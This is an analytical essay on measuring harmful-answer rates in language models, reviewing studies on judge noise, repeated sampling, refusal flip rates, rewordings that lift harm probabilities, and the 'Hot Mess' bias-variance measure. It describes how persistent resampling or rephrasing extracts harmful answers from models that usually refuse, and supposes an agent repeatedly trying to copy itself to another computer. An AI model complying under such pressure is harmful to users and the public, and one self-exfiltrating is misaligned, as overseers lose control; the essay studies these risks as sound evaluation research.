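Messing reached a similar result for safety. He had three judges grade 141 answers from four commercial models, and broke down the uncertainty in the average score. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and disagreements between judges about particular answers for another 16.7%. Repeat gradings of the same answers by the same judge contributed less than 0.5%, so regrading with one judge reduces only the smallest of these three sources. Because the answers were fixed, the result does not show how much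 the models' own answers vary. Messing projects that using three judges and three versions of the instructions would halve the standard error, and that going on to eight repeats and five versions would cut it by only another 5%.

More data can make the reported error bars less trustworthy. The error bars shrink as the number of prompts grows, but the error from the choice of judge stays the same, so the interval narrows around the wrong number. In Messing's safety and political-ideology applications, the naive standard errors were 53% to 70% too small.

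### Noise from hardware and training runs

Answers from the model under test can change between runs even at temperature 0. The physics-marking paper names batching as one cause, because commercial providers process many users' requests together. Another is mixture-of-experts routing, in which a model sends each token to only a few of its component networks. The effect on a harm rate can be small. When Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) reran 300 harmful prompts at a different batch size in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, the measured rate moved from 20.7% to 21.7%. Judges' labels do not always change between runs. Two of the paper's three judges gave identical labels to all 332 answers that happened to be graded twice, and the third changed nine labels.

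Latif and colleagues ran two greedy evaluations of the same small models with the same recorded settings, and the models ranked differently each time. One model, trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, had an unsafe rate 3.0 points above the starting model's in one run and 5.5 points below it in the other. They therefore based their main results on eight sampled answers to each of 200 prompts. In those results, the GRPO model's unsafe rate differed from the starting model's by −0.2 points, with a 95% interval from −1.9 to +1.6. Anyone who had published only one of the greedy runs would have reported that the training made the model more harmful or less harmful, when it probably had very little effect.

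Repeating a test on one model cannot remove the effect of chance during training. When Fraser and colleagues ran the same test five times on one fine-tuned model, the results varied more than the original model's, and enough that a lucky run could change a researcher's interpretation. But sampling probably doesn't explain the gap between their two most different training seeds, 0.73 and 0.82. At these rates, sampling would give a test of 440 requests a standard deviation of at most about 2 percentage points.

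Their main conclusion held because fine-tuning on ordinary human-written data raised harmfulness substantially in every case. Smaller effects were less robust, and with one fine-tuned copy instead of five, the researchers might have reached a different conclusion about temperature. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), a follow-up, found that conclusions about fine-tuning can also change with the benchmark and the judge. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025), a position paper, notes that chat templates and quantization (storing a model's parameters at lower precision) also differ between papers and often go unreported.

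This also affects how to read Latif and colleagues' best result, a fall of 5.5 points with an interval from 3.5 to 7.6. The interval covers random variation in the prompts and answers but not in training, because they trained only one copy with each method. Variation from training is noise to a researcher who wants to know whether a training method works, but not to the users of one released model, who get either the copy at 0.73 or the copy at 0.82 rather than the average.

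### A check with five fresh answers

In August 2026, Luo and colleagues tested how much sampling noise had affected their own results. They were studying whether a score computed from a model's internal workings, before it answers, predicts which requests will get a harmful answer. They measured the chance that the score ranks a request that got a harmful answer above one that did not, so 0.5 means no predictive value. With one greedy answer per request, the result for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.220, so the score mostly ranked the requests the wrong way round.

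They then sampled five new answers per request at temperature 1. The figure ranged from 0.202 to 0.252, depending on how they combined the five labels. A single answer per request had been enough for the main finding.

Single greedy answers also exaggerated how much three small models differed in which requests they failed on. The models failed to agree on 64% of the requests. To see how much disagreement chance would produce, the researchers shuffled all the sampled answers to each request among the three models. Single answers still disagreed 54% of the time, so sampling noise would account for about 85% of the apparent disagreement.

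A real difference between the models remained. When the researchers counted a request as a failure if at least one of its five answers was harmful, the models disagreed on 81% of requests, compared with 29% expected by chance. Averaging out chance variation, as this view recommends, corrected an exaggerated claim. But the clearest evidence that the models differ came from comparing their results on each request, which their three harm rates don't show.

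### Per-prompt rates or only their average

The view holds up if testers report the per-prompt rates. From a full list of these rates, anyone can calculate the harm rate, both variance components and the at-least-one-in-k rate for any k. They can also calculate how often the model flips between refusal and compliance, which Larsen treats as a safety defect, if each prompt's rate stays fixed and the tries are independent.

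The argument fails if testers report only the average, since models with the same harm rate can differ widely in how many prompts produce harm on repeated tries. Wang makes a similar point about correct answers. If someone can recognise a correct answer and keep trying, a model that succeeds 10% of the time on every question eventually solves more questions than one that always solves half of them and never solves the rest. The same reasoning applies to harmful answers when the people who want them can recognise them, as they often can.

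The average could still be enough if it determined how p is spread over prompts. Wang found that, across many tests of correctness, the success probabilities roughly followed a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1) whose shape depended only on the mean. If harm followed the same curve, half the variance would always lie between prompts, and a harm rate of 1% would imply that about 5% of prompts give a harmful answer within 100 tries. Without that assumption, the figure could be anywhere from 1% to 63%. But safety training pushes p towards zero on some kinds of request and not others, so there is little reason to expect harm to follow the same curve.

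A list of p values is not enough for graded harms either, because it leaves out severity. Fraser and colleagues' judge labelled some of the fine-tuned Mistral model's hate-speech answers as fulfilling the request. Those answers had a mean toxicity score of only about 0.3, but some were highly toxic.

A tester who wants the most precise harm rate from a fixed number of answers should collect one answer to each of as many prompts as possible, as the table of standard errors shows. But that design leaves the per-prompt rates, which the argument relies on, almost unknown. Testers who repeat each prompt, say, eight times can preserve this information by publishing how many prompts gave zero harmful answers, how many gave one, and so on up to eight. A reader can use those nine counts to estimate both variance components and the at-least-one-in-k rate for up to eight tries.

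## The case that repeated sampling reveals a risk the average hides

If the probability p of a harmful answer is 0.1, a set of eight answers to a prompt will include a harmful one more often than not. If p is 0.0001, fewer than one in a thousand such sets will. The second view is that such rare harms matter anyway, because users repeat their requests and companies deploy models at large scale. Angell and colleagues note that language models receive billions of requests a day. They calculate that a model with a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer, used a million times a day, will give one harmful answer a day on average.

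If a model gives a million answers a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful, the expected number of harmful answers is one a day. The chance of at least one on a given day is 1 − (1 − 10^−6)^1,000,000, or about 63%, and about a quarter of days would have two or more.

One persistent user and a large deployment both repeat requests, but the risks are different:

| p | Average number of tries until the first harmful answer | Chance of a harmful answer within 100 tries | Expected harmful answers in a million requests |
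|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | nearly 100% | 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 63% | 10,000 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 1% | 100 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

Someone retyping the same request by hand may well get a harmful answer at the rates in the top two rows, but will almost certainly give up first at the rates in the bottom two. Every row can matter across a deployment, because at a billion requests a day even the rate in the bottom row would produce a thousand harmful answers daily.

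But the last column is p times the number of requests. Anyone who knew the harm rate over the requests a model receives in use could calculate the expected number of harmful answers without knowing either kind of variance. Taken alone, the argument from scale is therefore a reason to measure the harm rate far more precisely. If one answer in a million is harmful, a benchmark that takes one answer to each of 313 prompts would yield a harmful answer in about one run in 3,000 and measure a harm rate of zero in the others.

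The calculation also depends on which requests people send, and most are harmless. If only one request in 1,000 can lead to a harmful answer, and p is one in a million for those, a million requests a day would produce a harmful answer about once every three years instead of once a day.

The argument from persistence can't be restated in terms of the harm rate alone, because the share of prompts that produce harm on repeated tries also depends on how the probability of harm, p, varies between prompts.

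### The worst of 25 continuations

Researchers were scoring the worst of many outputs before chat models with trained refusals became common. In *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues gave language models the openings of sentences from web text and had them write 25 continuations of each. They scored every continuation with Perspective API, took the highest score for each prompt, and averaged these maxima over prompts. They called the result the expected maximum toxicity. With s_1 to s_k for the scores of k continuations, it is

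E[max(s_1, ..., s_k)], with k = 25

With yes/no labels the maximum is 1 if any answer is harmful and 0 otherwise, so this measure becomes the at-least-one-in-k rate.

Models with the same mean score can have different expected maximums. Model C always scores 0.1, so its expected maximum over 25 answers is 0.1. Model D scores 1 on a tenth of its answers and 0 on the rest, so its expected maximum over 25 answers is 0.93.

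The comparison depends heavily on k, though. Over 25 answers, model X (a harm of 10 in one answer in 100) has an expected maximum of 2.2. Model Y, whose worst answers do a harm of 100 but occur only once in 20,000, has an expected maximum of 2.0, so it looks slightly safer. Over 10,000 answers, the expected maximum is 10 for X and about 43 for Y. A tester who samples only 25 answers can estimate the worst harm in an ordinary session but may learn nothing about the worst harm across a deployment.

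### How often refusals flip

Larsen asked how often a model changes its decision about the same request. He sent 876 direct requests for harmful behaviour from the AdvBench and HarmBench benchmarks to four models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model answered each request five times at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0), which produced 70,080 answers.

His Safety Stability Index is the share of answers to a prompt that carry the most common label. If n_c is the number of answers with label c, out of N answers in all, then

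SSI = max_c(n_c) / N

A prompt with 17 refusals, two partial answers and one full compliance scores 0.85, and an even split over the three labels would score about a third. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if it scores below 0.8. He also reports a flip rate, the share of prompts whose answers do not all get the same label. When all of a prompt's answers were sampled at the same temperature, the flip rate averaged 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.

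These flip rates come from five answers per prompt, and like the at-least-one-in-k rate, they rise with the number of answers. Suppose a model complies with a request 5% of the time and otherwise refuses. The chance of seeing a flip is 23% with five answers and 64% with 20. Flip rates from studies that use different numbers of answers per prompt are therefore not comparable.

A flip also does not always involve a seriously harmful answer. When Larsen pooled all 20 answers per prompt, the flip rate averaged 24.9% across the four models, but it fell to 11.4% when he counted partial answers as refusals. So on more than half of the prompts that flipped, the model only switched between refusing and giving a hedged, partial answer. A few of the flips at temperature 0 occurred because the judge gave different labels to identical text.

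Larsen also measured how reliable a single answer is. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the majority label of all 20 answers 92.5% of the time. A single answer matched the majority label of five answers 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. He recommends at least three answers per prompt, which brings the pooled agreement to 95%.

Agreement with the majority label is the wrong standard for rare harm. If a model refuses a request 19 times and complies once, the majority label is "refuse", and a tester who sees a single refusal agrees with it despite missing the harmful answer. Three answers are usually enough to find the majority label, but if each answer has a 5% chance of being harmful, they include a harmful one only 14% of the time. If the chance is 0.3%, they do so less than 1% of the time.

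Across the four models, Larsen found 454 combinations of a prompt and a model with at least one fully compliant answer, about 13% of all combinations. He used each combination's compliance rate to calculate how many tries a persistent user would need on average to get the first compliant answer. The median was two, and for 69% of the combinations it was five or fewer. He concludes that repetition is a practical weakness even on prompts that models usually refuse. But a median of two tries means that in about half of these cases the model complied at least half the time, so a test with one answer per prompt would have caught many of them. With 20 answers per combination, the lowest measurable compliance rate above zero is 5%, so the study provides little evidence about the harms that only repetition can find.

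### A stable model can be a permissive one

A more basic defect of the stability index is that a model scores a perfect 1 if it complies with every harmful request. A model that refuses 19 times and complies once gets the same score as one that refuses once and complies 19 times.

| Model | Mean stability index | Flip rate | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.965 | 18.4% | 78.5% |
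| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.944 | 27.3% | 79.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.938 | 27.7% | 92.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.938 | 26.3% | 81.3% |

Gemma has the most stable answers and refuses least often. Qwen 3 refuses most often and ties for last on stability. A developer who chose between them by the stability index would pick Gemma, whose refusal rate on harmful requests is 14 percentage points lower.

Larsen suggests that there may be a trade-off between stability and caution. Four models are too few to establish one, and Gemma's refusal rate is less than a point below Llama's. But the objection to a consistency index holds even without a trade-off in real models, because the index by definition scores a model that always complies with harmful requests the same as one that always refuses. The at-least-one-in-k rate avoids this problem because a model that always complies gets the worst possible value.

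The index is still useful when reported next to the refusal rate, because readers can then see whether the harmful answers come from a few prompts that always fail or from many that fail occasionally.

### Borrowing from reliability engineering

Engineers test electronic parts under unusual heat, voltage or vibration so that hidden faults show up sooner. Broadwater applies this idea to language models in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*. The tester sends the same prompt many times and stresses the model by raising the sampling temperature or slightly changing the wording. The tester then multiplies the share of answers that fail by the expected number of requests to get the expected number of failures in use.

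Broadwater tested four models (GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B) on about 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories in the AIR-BENCH 2024 benchmark. A shallow test, styled on ordinary benchmarks, took three answers per prompt at temperature 0. The deep test took 100 answers per prompt at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8.

On the shallow test, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma 3N E4B looked almost equally safe, with scores of 0.989 and 0.978 out of 1. On the deep test at temperature 0, 19.5% of Gemma's answers failed, compared with 7.8% of GPT-OSS's. Broadwater takes this as evidence that shallow testing hides real differences in risk.

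The size of the difference depends heavily on what counts as a failure. The broad definition behind these figures includes gibberish and evasive answers, which avoid a harmful request without plainly refusing it. If only harmful answers count, the rates are 5.4% for Gemma and 1.3% for GPT-OSS. If evasive answers count too but gibberish does not, they are 19.5% and 1.7%. Gemma fails more often than GPT-OSS on every definition, by a factor of 2.5 to 11.

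A larger problem is that something other than the number of answers per prompt must have changed between the shallow and deep tests, perhaps the way the judge's labels became scores. In the shallow test, a safe answer scores 1, an evasive one 0.5, and a harmful or incoherent one 0. In the deep test, 80.5% of Gemma's answers were safe and 14.1% were evasive, which would score about 0.88 on the same scale. The prompts and temperature were the same, so three answers per prompt should also average about 0.88, with a standard error of at most 0.017. The reported shallow score of 0.978 is about six standard errors higher. If the three answers per prompt had received the same labels as the hundred in the deep test, the shallow test would probably have shown Gemma's high failure rate too.

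For these two models, the deep test therefore mostly adds a more precise harm rate, as proponents of the first view recommend. Repetition does add some information about how many prompts produced no failures. That count was lower in the deep test for every model, but some drop was inevitable because each extra answer is another chance to fail.

The analogy with heat and voltage is also imperfect, because raising the sampling temperature doesn't reliably bring out more failures. In a preliminary test on Gemma, the failure rate rose from 5.5% at temperature 0 to 7.6% at 1.0. In the main test, the rate barely changed for three of the models, and for GPT-OSS it fell from about 8% at temperature 0 to about 3% at 0.8. Most of GPT-OSS's failures at temperature 0 were gibberish, so the higher temperature may have made its answers more coherent.

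### Ten thousand answers per prompt

A hundred answers will usually miss a harm that occurs once in 10,000. The strongest evidence that such harms are common comes from Angell and colleagues, who sampled 10,000 answers at temperature 1 to each of 313 requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without jailbreaks. They compared the share of requests that got a harmful answer from one greedy sample with the share that got at least one harmful answer in the 10,000.

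| Model | One greedy answer | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last four models are hard to distinguish with a greedy test, where their rates range only from 1.6% (five requests) to 0.3% (one request). After 10,000 answers per request, the same models range from 74% to 18%.

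Given the upper limit on the at-least-one-in-k rate, the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B is compatible with a harm rate as low as 0.013%. Most people would call that harm rate negligible, yet a model with it could give at least one harmful answer to about three-quarters of the requests on a standard benchmark when each is sampled k times. Repeated sampling can therefore reveal a risk that the average hides.

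The comparison has two weaknesses. The two columns differ in temperature as well as in the number of answers, so some of the rise may come from sampling at temperature 1 rather than from drawing more answers. A single answer at temperature 1 would have been a better baseline. More seriously, the judge could make a mistake on any of the 10,000 answers. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, at random, then 63% of requests would have at least one answer flagged as harmful even if the model never gave a harmful one. The judge was a small model with two billion parameters, so its error rate was probably higher than that.

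False alarms probably don't explain the result, however. The same judge labelled the answers from all five models. Even if every request counted against Olmo-3-7B were a false alarm, the judge's error rate would be about one in 50,000, and at that rate false alarms would account for about 18 of Llama-3.1-8B's 74 points. They could account for more only if the judge mislabelled Llama's refusals much more often than Olmo's. That is possible, since style does affect judges' labels. It would be worth having people read the flagged answer for each request that produced only one.

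All five models are small and open-weight, and none writes out its reasoning before answering. Phi-4, the largest, is among the better models, but Olmo-3-7B does better still at half the size, so size alone doesn't seem to determine the results. It's unclear how much of this carries over to the largest commercial models.

### The same request in other words

Someone who gets a refusal is more likely to rephrase the request than to resend it unchanged. To test the effect of rephrasing, Angell and colleagues asked another model, Grok-3, to write 25 innocent rewordings of each of the 313 requests. Grok-3 declined to reword four, which left 309. The researchers then estimated p for every version with importance sampling, which needs far fewer answers than direct counting.

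For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, these were the estimates for the original and for the most harmful of its 25 rewordings:

| Model | Original wording | Most harmful rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.0000009 | 0.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0000001 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0002 | 0.45 |

The right-hand column shows the worst of 25 rewordings, so a typical rewording would shift p by less. The smallest numbers on the left are uncertain, because checking them by direct sampling would take millions of answers. The high values are better supported, because when the researchers sampled the worst rewordings directly, harmful answers appeared after far fewer tries, in line with the estimates.

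This result supports the second view, because a test of one wording can miss nearly all of the risk. If users chose among the 26 versions of this request at random, Phi-4 would give a harmful answer at least 0.7% of the time, thousands of times more often than with the original wording alone. But the result also shows the limits of repeating a single prompt. A tester who drew 10,000 answers from Phi-4 to the original wording would have about a 1% chance of seeing any harm. Drawing one answer to each of the 26 versions would give at least a 19% chance, and drawing ten to each, or 260 in total, would give at least an 88% chance.

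Repeating prompts is still useful. The worst rewordings for Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B drew refusals most of the time, so a single answer to each would usually have missed the harmful ones. A sensible design would cover many wordings first and repeat each one a modest number of times. Angell and colleagues conclude that p for one wording is by itself a poor guide to how a model behaves in use.

### What the harmful answers contain

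A count of harmful answers doesn't measure how severe they are. In *HarmProfile*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected more than 80,000 harmful outputs from 23 models, including recent large ones from the DeepSeek, GPT, Gemini and Grok families, and sorted them into 15 categories such as fraud, harassment and weapons. They scored severity by averaging an automated grader's score with how often another model picked the output as the more harmful of a pair. They scored variety by combining measures of repeated wording, similar meaning and the range of topics.

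Average severity ranged from 0.40 for the mildest model to about 0.70 for the worst. Models also differed in which kinds of harm produced their most severe outputs. GLM-5.1 scored 0.91 on financial scams but 0.47 on dehumanising content, while Grok-4.1-Fast scored 0.87 on helping people get round safeguards and 0.35 on copyright. Two models with the same harm rate could therefore do quite different amounts of damage.

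*HarmProfile* describes what models produce when they fail, but does not report how often they fail. Its outputs are not a random sample of failures, because the researchers' procedure encouraged severe and varied content and did not let a model repeat a category. The severity scores are best read as a sign of what the models can produce. A rare harmful answer given to an ordinary user might well be milder.

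The paper claims that harmfulness and variety both grow with capability, but its results support only the claim about variety. Variety was significantly correlated with a model's general ability (0.55), but the correlation for severity of harm was 0.35 and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.149).

In one of the paper's experiments, Ma and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Flash produce over 5,000 hateful outputs without giving it any topics. New topics had become rare after about 3,000 outputs, but when the researchers supplied 100 topics that had not come up, the model produced valid outputs for every one. They conclude that new topics became rare because of the method, not because the model had reached the limit of what it could produce. Repeating a set-up reveals only part of a model's harmful outputs, and new inputs can bring out the rest. Rewording shows the same thing on a smaller scale.

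### How much harm a rare answer adds

A sceptic can accept all these numbers and still doubt that the rare answers matter, because some of them are not very harmful. Angell and colleagues print an answer about forged identity documents that just reached their cutoff of 0.75. It offered general information, warned that forgery is illegal, and then gave what it called "general steps". In the first version of Larsen's paper, the least stable prompts were mostly requests for copyrighted text such as song lyrics, which a model can answer inconsistently with little danger.

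Harmful answers can also be wrong. Ma and colleagues cite one study in which attacks reduced the quality of answers by up to 92%, and another which found that many apparently successful attacks had produced invented content. A person who gets one set of instructions among 9,999 refusals also has little reason to trust it. Both studies concern attacks, however, and a rare answer to a plain request might be better or worse.

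The added harm also depends on what else the person could do. Someone with a copy of an open-weight model does not need to ask it 10,000 times, because they can weaken its refusals directly, as Angell and colleagues did to make their estimates. Someone using a commercial service can rephrase the request. If a new wording raises p from one in a million to one in five, the old wording adds almost nothing to the danger. For determined users, the best measure is therefore probably the chance of harm within a realistic number of varied attempts. The share of prompts that fail within 10,000 identical attempts overstates the risk.

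A sceptic might add that this point is weaker if the attempts are automatic. Software can resend a request thousands of times and have a second model check the answers. At the prices Broadwater paid, 10,000 labelled answers would cost less than a dollar. A company that runs a commercial model can look for thousands of identical requests from one account, but a test of the model alone doesn't measure that protection.

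The objection is weakest where nobody is trying to obtain a harmful answer. A person in distress who asks for advice, or a patient who asks about a dose, sends the request once and may act on the reply. They have not seen the thousands of good answers that other people got, so they have no reason to distrust theirs. Each failure reaches a different person, and the expected number of failures across the deployment is the right thing to count. Yet most of the evidence for the second view comes from requests for help with wrongdoing. Angell and colleagues also used harmless questions to test for flattery and invented facts, but only 20 for each, and they chose leading questions because ordinary ones would almost never have produced a failure.

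## The case that variance shows what kind of failure a model has

A tester who gets a harmful answer can send the same prompt again to see whether the harm recurs. On the third view, the result is evidence about the cause. A model that fails the same way every time may have learned the wrong goal, while the failures of a model that fails now and then, in a different way each time, are more like accidents.

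In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) set out this view and built a measure to test it. They did the research for a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic. They compare inconsistent failures to industrial accidents. Their blog post about the paper gives the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. Consistent failures are closer to an older fear, that a very capable AI will pursue a goal nobody intended.

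Erratic and consistent failures need different remedies. A developer can reduce erratic failures by combining several attempts or adding checks that catch mistakes along the way. Neither helps much if every attempt goes wrong in the same way. The developer then has to change what the model learned, and may first have to find out what the training actually rewarded.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

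Let t be the target, meaning the score of a correct outcome. Let s be the score of one attempt and m the mean score over repeated attempts. Then

E[(s − t)²] = (m − t)² + E[(s − m)²]

The left side is the error. The first term on the right is the squared bias, which measures how far the average attempt is from the target, and the second is the variance. Statisticians usually apply this formula to many retrained copies of a model, but Hägele and colleagues keep one model fixed and run it repeatedly.

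Error incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. For a set of questions, the researchers add up each quantity before dividing:

Error incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error

Bias is the distance from a target, so it is undefined without one. A multiple-choice question has a target because one option is correct, and a programming task has one because the program either passes a test or fails it. A request for a poem has no single correct answer, so a tester can measure how much the poems differ from one another but not their bias.

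Because error incoherence is a share, it can rise while a model becomes more consistent. Suppose a developer improves a model like this:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Squared bias | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Variance | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Error | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Error incoherence | 25% | 70% |

The improved model has a quarter of the original's error and varies less from run to run, but its error incoherence is nearly three times as high because bias fell faster than variance.

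### What the measure gives for rare harms

The derivation below extends Hägele and colleagues' formula to yes/no harm labels. It does not come from their paper, which does not apply the measure to harmful answers, but they score the tests in their coding experiment the same way.

The target for a harm label is 0, since the model should never give a harmful answer. The mean label is p, the per-prompt harm probability, so the squared bias is p² and the variance is p(1 − p). The error is their sum, p. Error incoherence is the variance divided by the error, so for a single prompt it is 1 − p.

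| p | Squared bias | Variance | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |
| 0.003 | 0.000009 | 0.002991 | 99.7% |

A model that gives a harmful answer half the time is as unpredictable as a yes/no label allows, but its error incoherence is only 50%. A value near 100% means that the model is almost always harmless. The blog post by Hägele and colleagues describes a value of 1 (100%) as random errors, the "hot mess" case, which is misleading for yes/no harm labels and for multiple-choice questions. If the error on a multiple-choice question is the squared distance between the model's answer and the correct one, pure guessing among four options also scores 50%.

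On a single prompt, then, error incoherence provides no information beyond p. Training that makes harm rarer will raise error incoherence, whatever caused the harm.

Over many prompts it does add something. The pooled value is

1 − E[p²]/E[p]

which is 0.99 for model A, where every prompt has a 1% risk, and 0 for model B, where one prompt in 100 always fails. The formula has a simple meaning. Pick one of the model's harmful answers at random and send its prompt again. Error incoherence is the chance that the new answer is harmless.

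Error incoherence equals 1 − m − Var(p)/m, so anyone who knows the harm rate m and the between-prompt variance Var(p) can calculate it. Models with different mixtures of failures can also have nearly the same error incoherence. For example, it is about 50% both for a model in which 2% of prompts fail half the time and the rest never do, and for one in which 0.5% of prompts always fail and the rest fail once in 200 tries. About half of the second model's harmful answers come from prompts that always fail, whereas the first model has no such prompts.

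### What the researchers tested

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and open-weight Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The first three were among the leading models in the summer of 2025, when the team did the research, and newer models may behave differently. Each model answered each question at least 30 times.

The multiple-choice questions came from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and from MMLU. Before each question, the researchers placed one of ten sets of worked examples, and they sampled three answers for each set. The measured variance therefore includes the effects of both changing the prompt and random sampling. For these questions, the main results use a version of the split based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A squared-error version gave similar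 patterns.

For coding, the models attempted the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which come from real software projects. Each task has unit tests, which are small automatic checks on the code, and the researchers recorded which tests each attempt passed. Even very different programs count as the same outcome if they pass the same tests.

The safety questions are about a model's own attitudes, such as whether it would accept being shut down or having its training objectives changed. Sonnet 4 switched between the two options on almost every sample of one question about disconnection, but the researchers chose that example because its variance was among the highest in the set. None of these experiments counts harmful answers to dangerous requests, so they are only indirect evidence about harmful output.

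Thirty answers would also be too few to study rare harms. A harm with p = 0.003 would be absent from about 91% of sets of 30 answers. The researchers found that 30 answers give stable averages over all questions, but not necessarily stable estimates for any one question.

### Longer reasoning

These models write out their reasoning before they answer. When the researchers sorted questions by the average length of this reasoning, error incoherence rose with length for every model. On coding tasks, where they counted actions instead, incoherence rose with the number of actions. The relationship was almost the same for Qwen3 models of every size, even though the larger ones were more accurate.

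Harder questions take more reasoning, so difficulty might explain the pattern. To check, the researchers split the attempts at each question at the median reasoning length. Accuracy was similar in both halves, but error incoherence was substantially higher in the attempts with longer reasoning.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, offers a different explanation. A short argument may justify only one or two of the options, while a long one can make a plausible case for more of them. Longer attempts would then give more varied answers because of how the questions are built, whichever model answered them. A third possibility is that leaving the answer open in the early steps makes a model both reason for longer and vary more in its final answers.

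Testing whether length itself causes inconsistency requires changing the length. The paper comes closest to this in an experiment with reasoning budgets, settings that let a model reason more before it answers. Larger budgets improved accuracy and slightly lowered error incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. If more reasoning made answers erratic, one would expect incoherence to rise. The researchers suggest that larger budgets help models backtrack and correct mistakes. They counted how often Qwen3 models wrote "Wait" in their reasoning as a sign of this, but found no clear pattern.

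They also offer a theoretical reason for the trend: variance accumulates over a long series of steps unless something corrects it. But bias accumulates too, and in a simple model its square grows faster than the variance. Suppose each step adds a random error with variance 1 and a consistent error of 0.1. After n steps the variance is n and the squared bias is (0.1n)², so error incoherence falls from 99% after one step to 50% after 100. Accumulation alone doesn't explain the trend, so the explanation would need something more, such as early random choices that send later steps in different directions.

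The correlation between length and inconsistency is still the paper's best-supported result. It is weaker for safety than for science questions or coding, because the researchers left out multiple-choice safety question sets that showed no noticeable trend. Some of the agreement among the remaining sets comes from that selection.

### Larger models

The effect of model size is less clear. To estimate difficulty, the researchers grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model they tested reasoned about them. Larger models had lower error in every group. Error incoherence fell with size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, although the rise was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar rise on the hardest MMLU questions, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not.

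The paper's abstract emphasises that larger models were more incoherent "in several settings". RobertM, a LessWrong user, objects in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026) that this is selective, because error incoherence stayed the same or fell with size in most experiments. He notes that for Gemma 3 it fell in four of the five groups of questions. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, disagreed in a reply. He counted three experimental settings and said that two of them show a robust positive relation between intelligence and error incoherence.

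Neither of those settings involves sampling a language model repeatedly. One is a survey in which five people ranked 60 entities by intelligence and six others ranked them by coherence. The entities included AI models, animals, famous people and organisations, so the survey measures 11 people's opinions and uses a very broad idea of coherence.

In the other setting, the team trained very small models (47,000 to 5 million parameters) to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models grew, bias fell much faster than variance. But the researchers ran the models at temperature 0 from 4,096 different starting points, so the variance comes from the starting points and is more like between-prompt variance than the spread of repeated answers.

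That leaves only the language-model experiments, and their results are mixed. The revised blog post calls the relationship between intelligence and error incoherence inconsistent, which seems right. Sohl-Dickstein's narrower claim, that greater intelligence doesn't consistently make errors on fixed tasks less incoherent, also fits the data.

### Trying several times

Averaging should reduce inconsistent failures, whatever their cause. Hägele and colleagues drew 320 answers to each GPQA question from o4-mini, had the model state a probability for each option, and averaged these probabilities over groups of up to 32 answers. The variance was inversely proportional to group size and the bias stayed the same, as theory predicts. For the improved model in the table of bias and variance above, averaging seven attempts would cut the variance from 0.07 to 0.01 and the error from 0.10 to 0.04. Averaging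 more attempts could not bring the error below 0.03, the squared bias.

Text can't be averaged, but software could draw three answers to each request and refuse if at least two are refusals. For model A, this would lower the chance of a harmful answer from 1% to about 0.03%. For model B, it would change nothing, because its failing prompt would produce a harmful answer all three times. On a prompt with a p of 0.6, voting would raise the chance of a harmful answer from 60% to about 65%.

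This is the best practical argument for the third view. Models A and B have the same harm rate, so a developer who knew only that rate could not tell whether voting would work. But the developer would need to know only how often a harmful answer recurs, not anything about the models' goals.

Voting also has to happen before the model does anything irreversible, such as deleting a file or sending an email. Hägele and colleagues make the same point and expect that agents will need other ways to correct their errors.

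### Whether variance rules out a goal

The larger claim is that inconsistent failures are evidence against a hidden or mistaken goal. David Johnston argues for it in a comment on RobertM's post. A very capable model with the wrong objective would know the best way to achieve it and do that every time, unless randomising worked at least as well. A model that picked a new objective on every run would keep undoing its own work. Frequent inconsistent failures would then suggest that the model is confused. But Johnston thinks the paper provides only extremely weak evidence about much more capable AI.

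His exception for randomising matters because, as another commenter notes, the best strategy in many games is a random one. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who wants to beat a skilled opponent should choose among the three moves at random, with equal probability, so the moves vary as much as possible while the goal stays the same.

The result also depends on what the tester scores. An agent might always try to copy itself to another computer, by email on one run and by file upload on the next. If the tester scores whether the agent tried to copy itself, p is 1 and error incoherence is 0, which correctly suggests a consistent tendency. If the tester instead measures how similar the agent's commands are, the same behaviour looks erratic.

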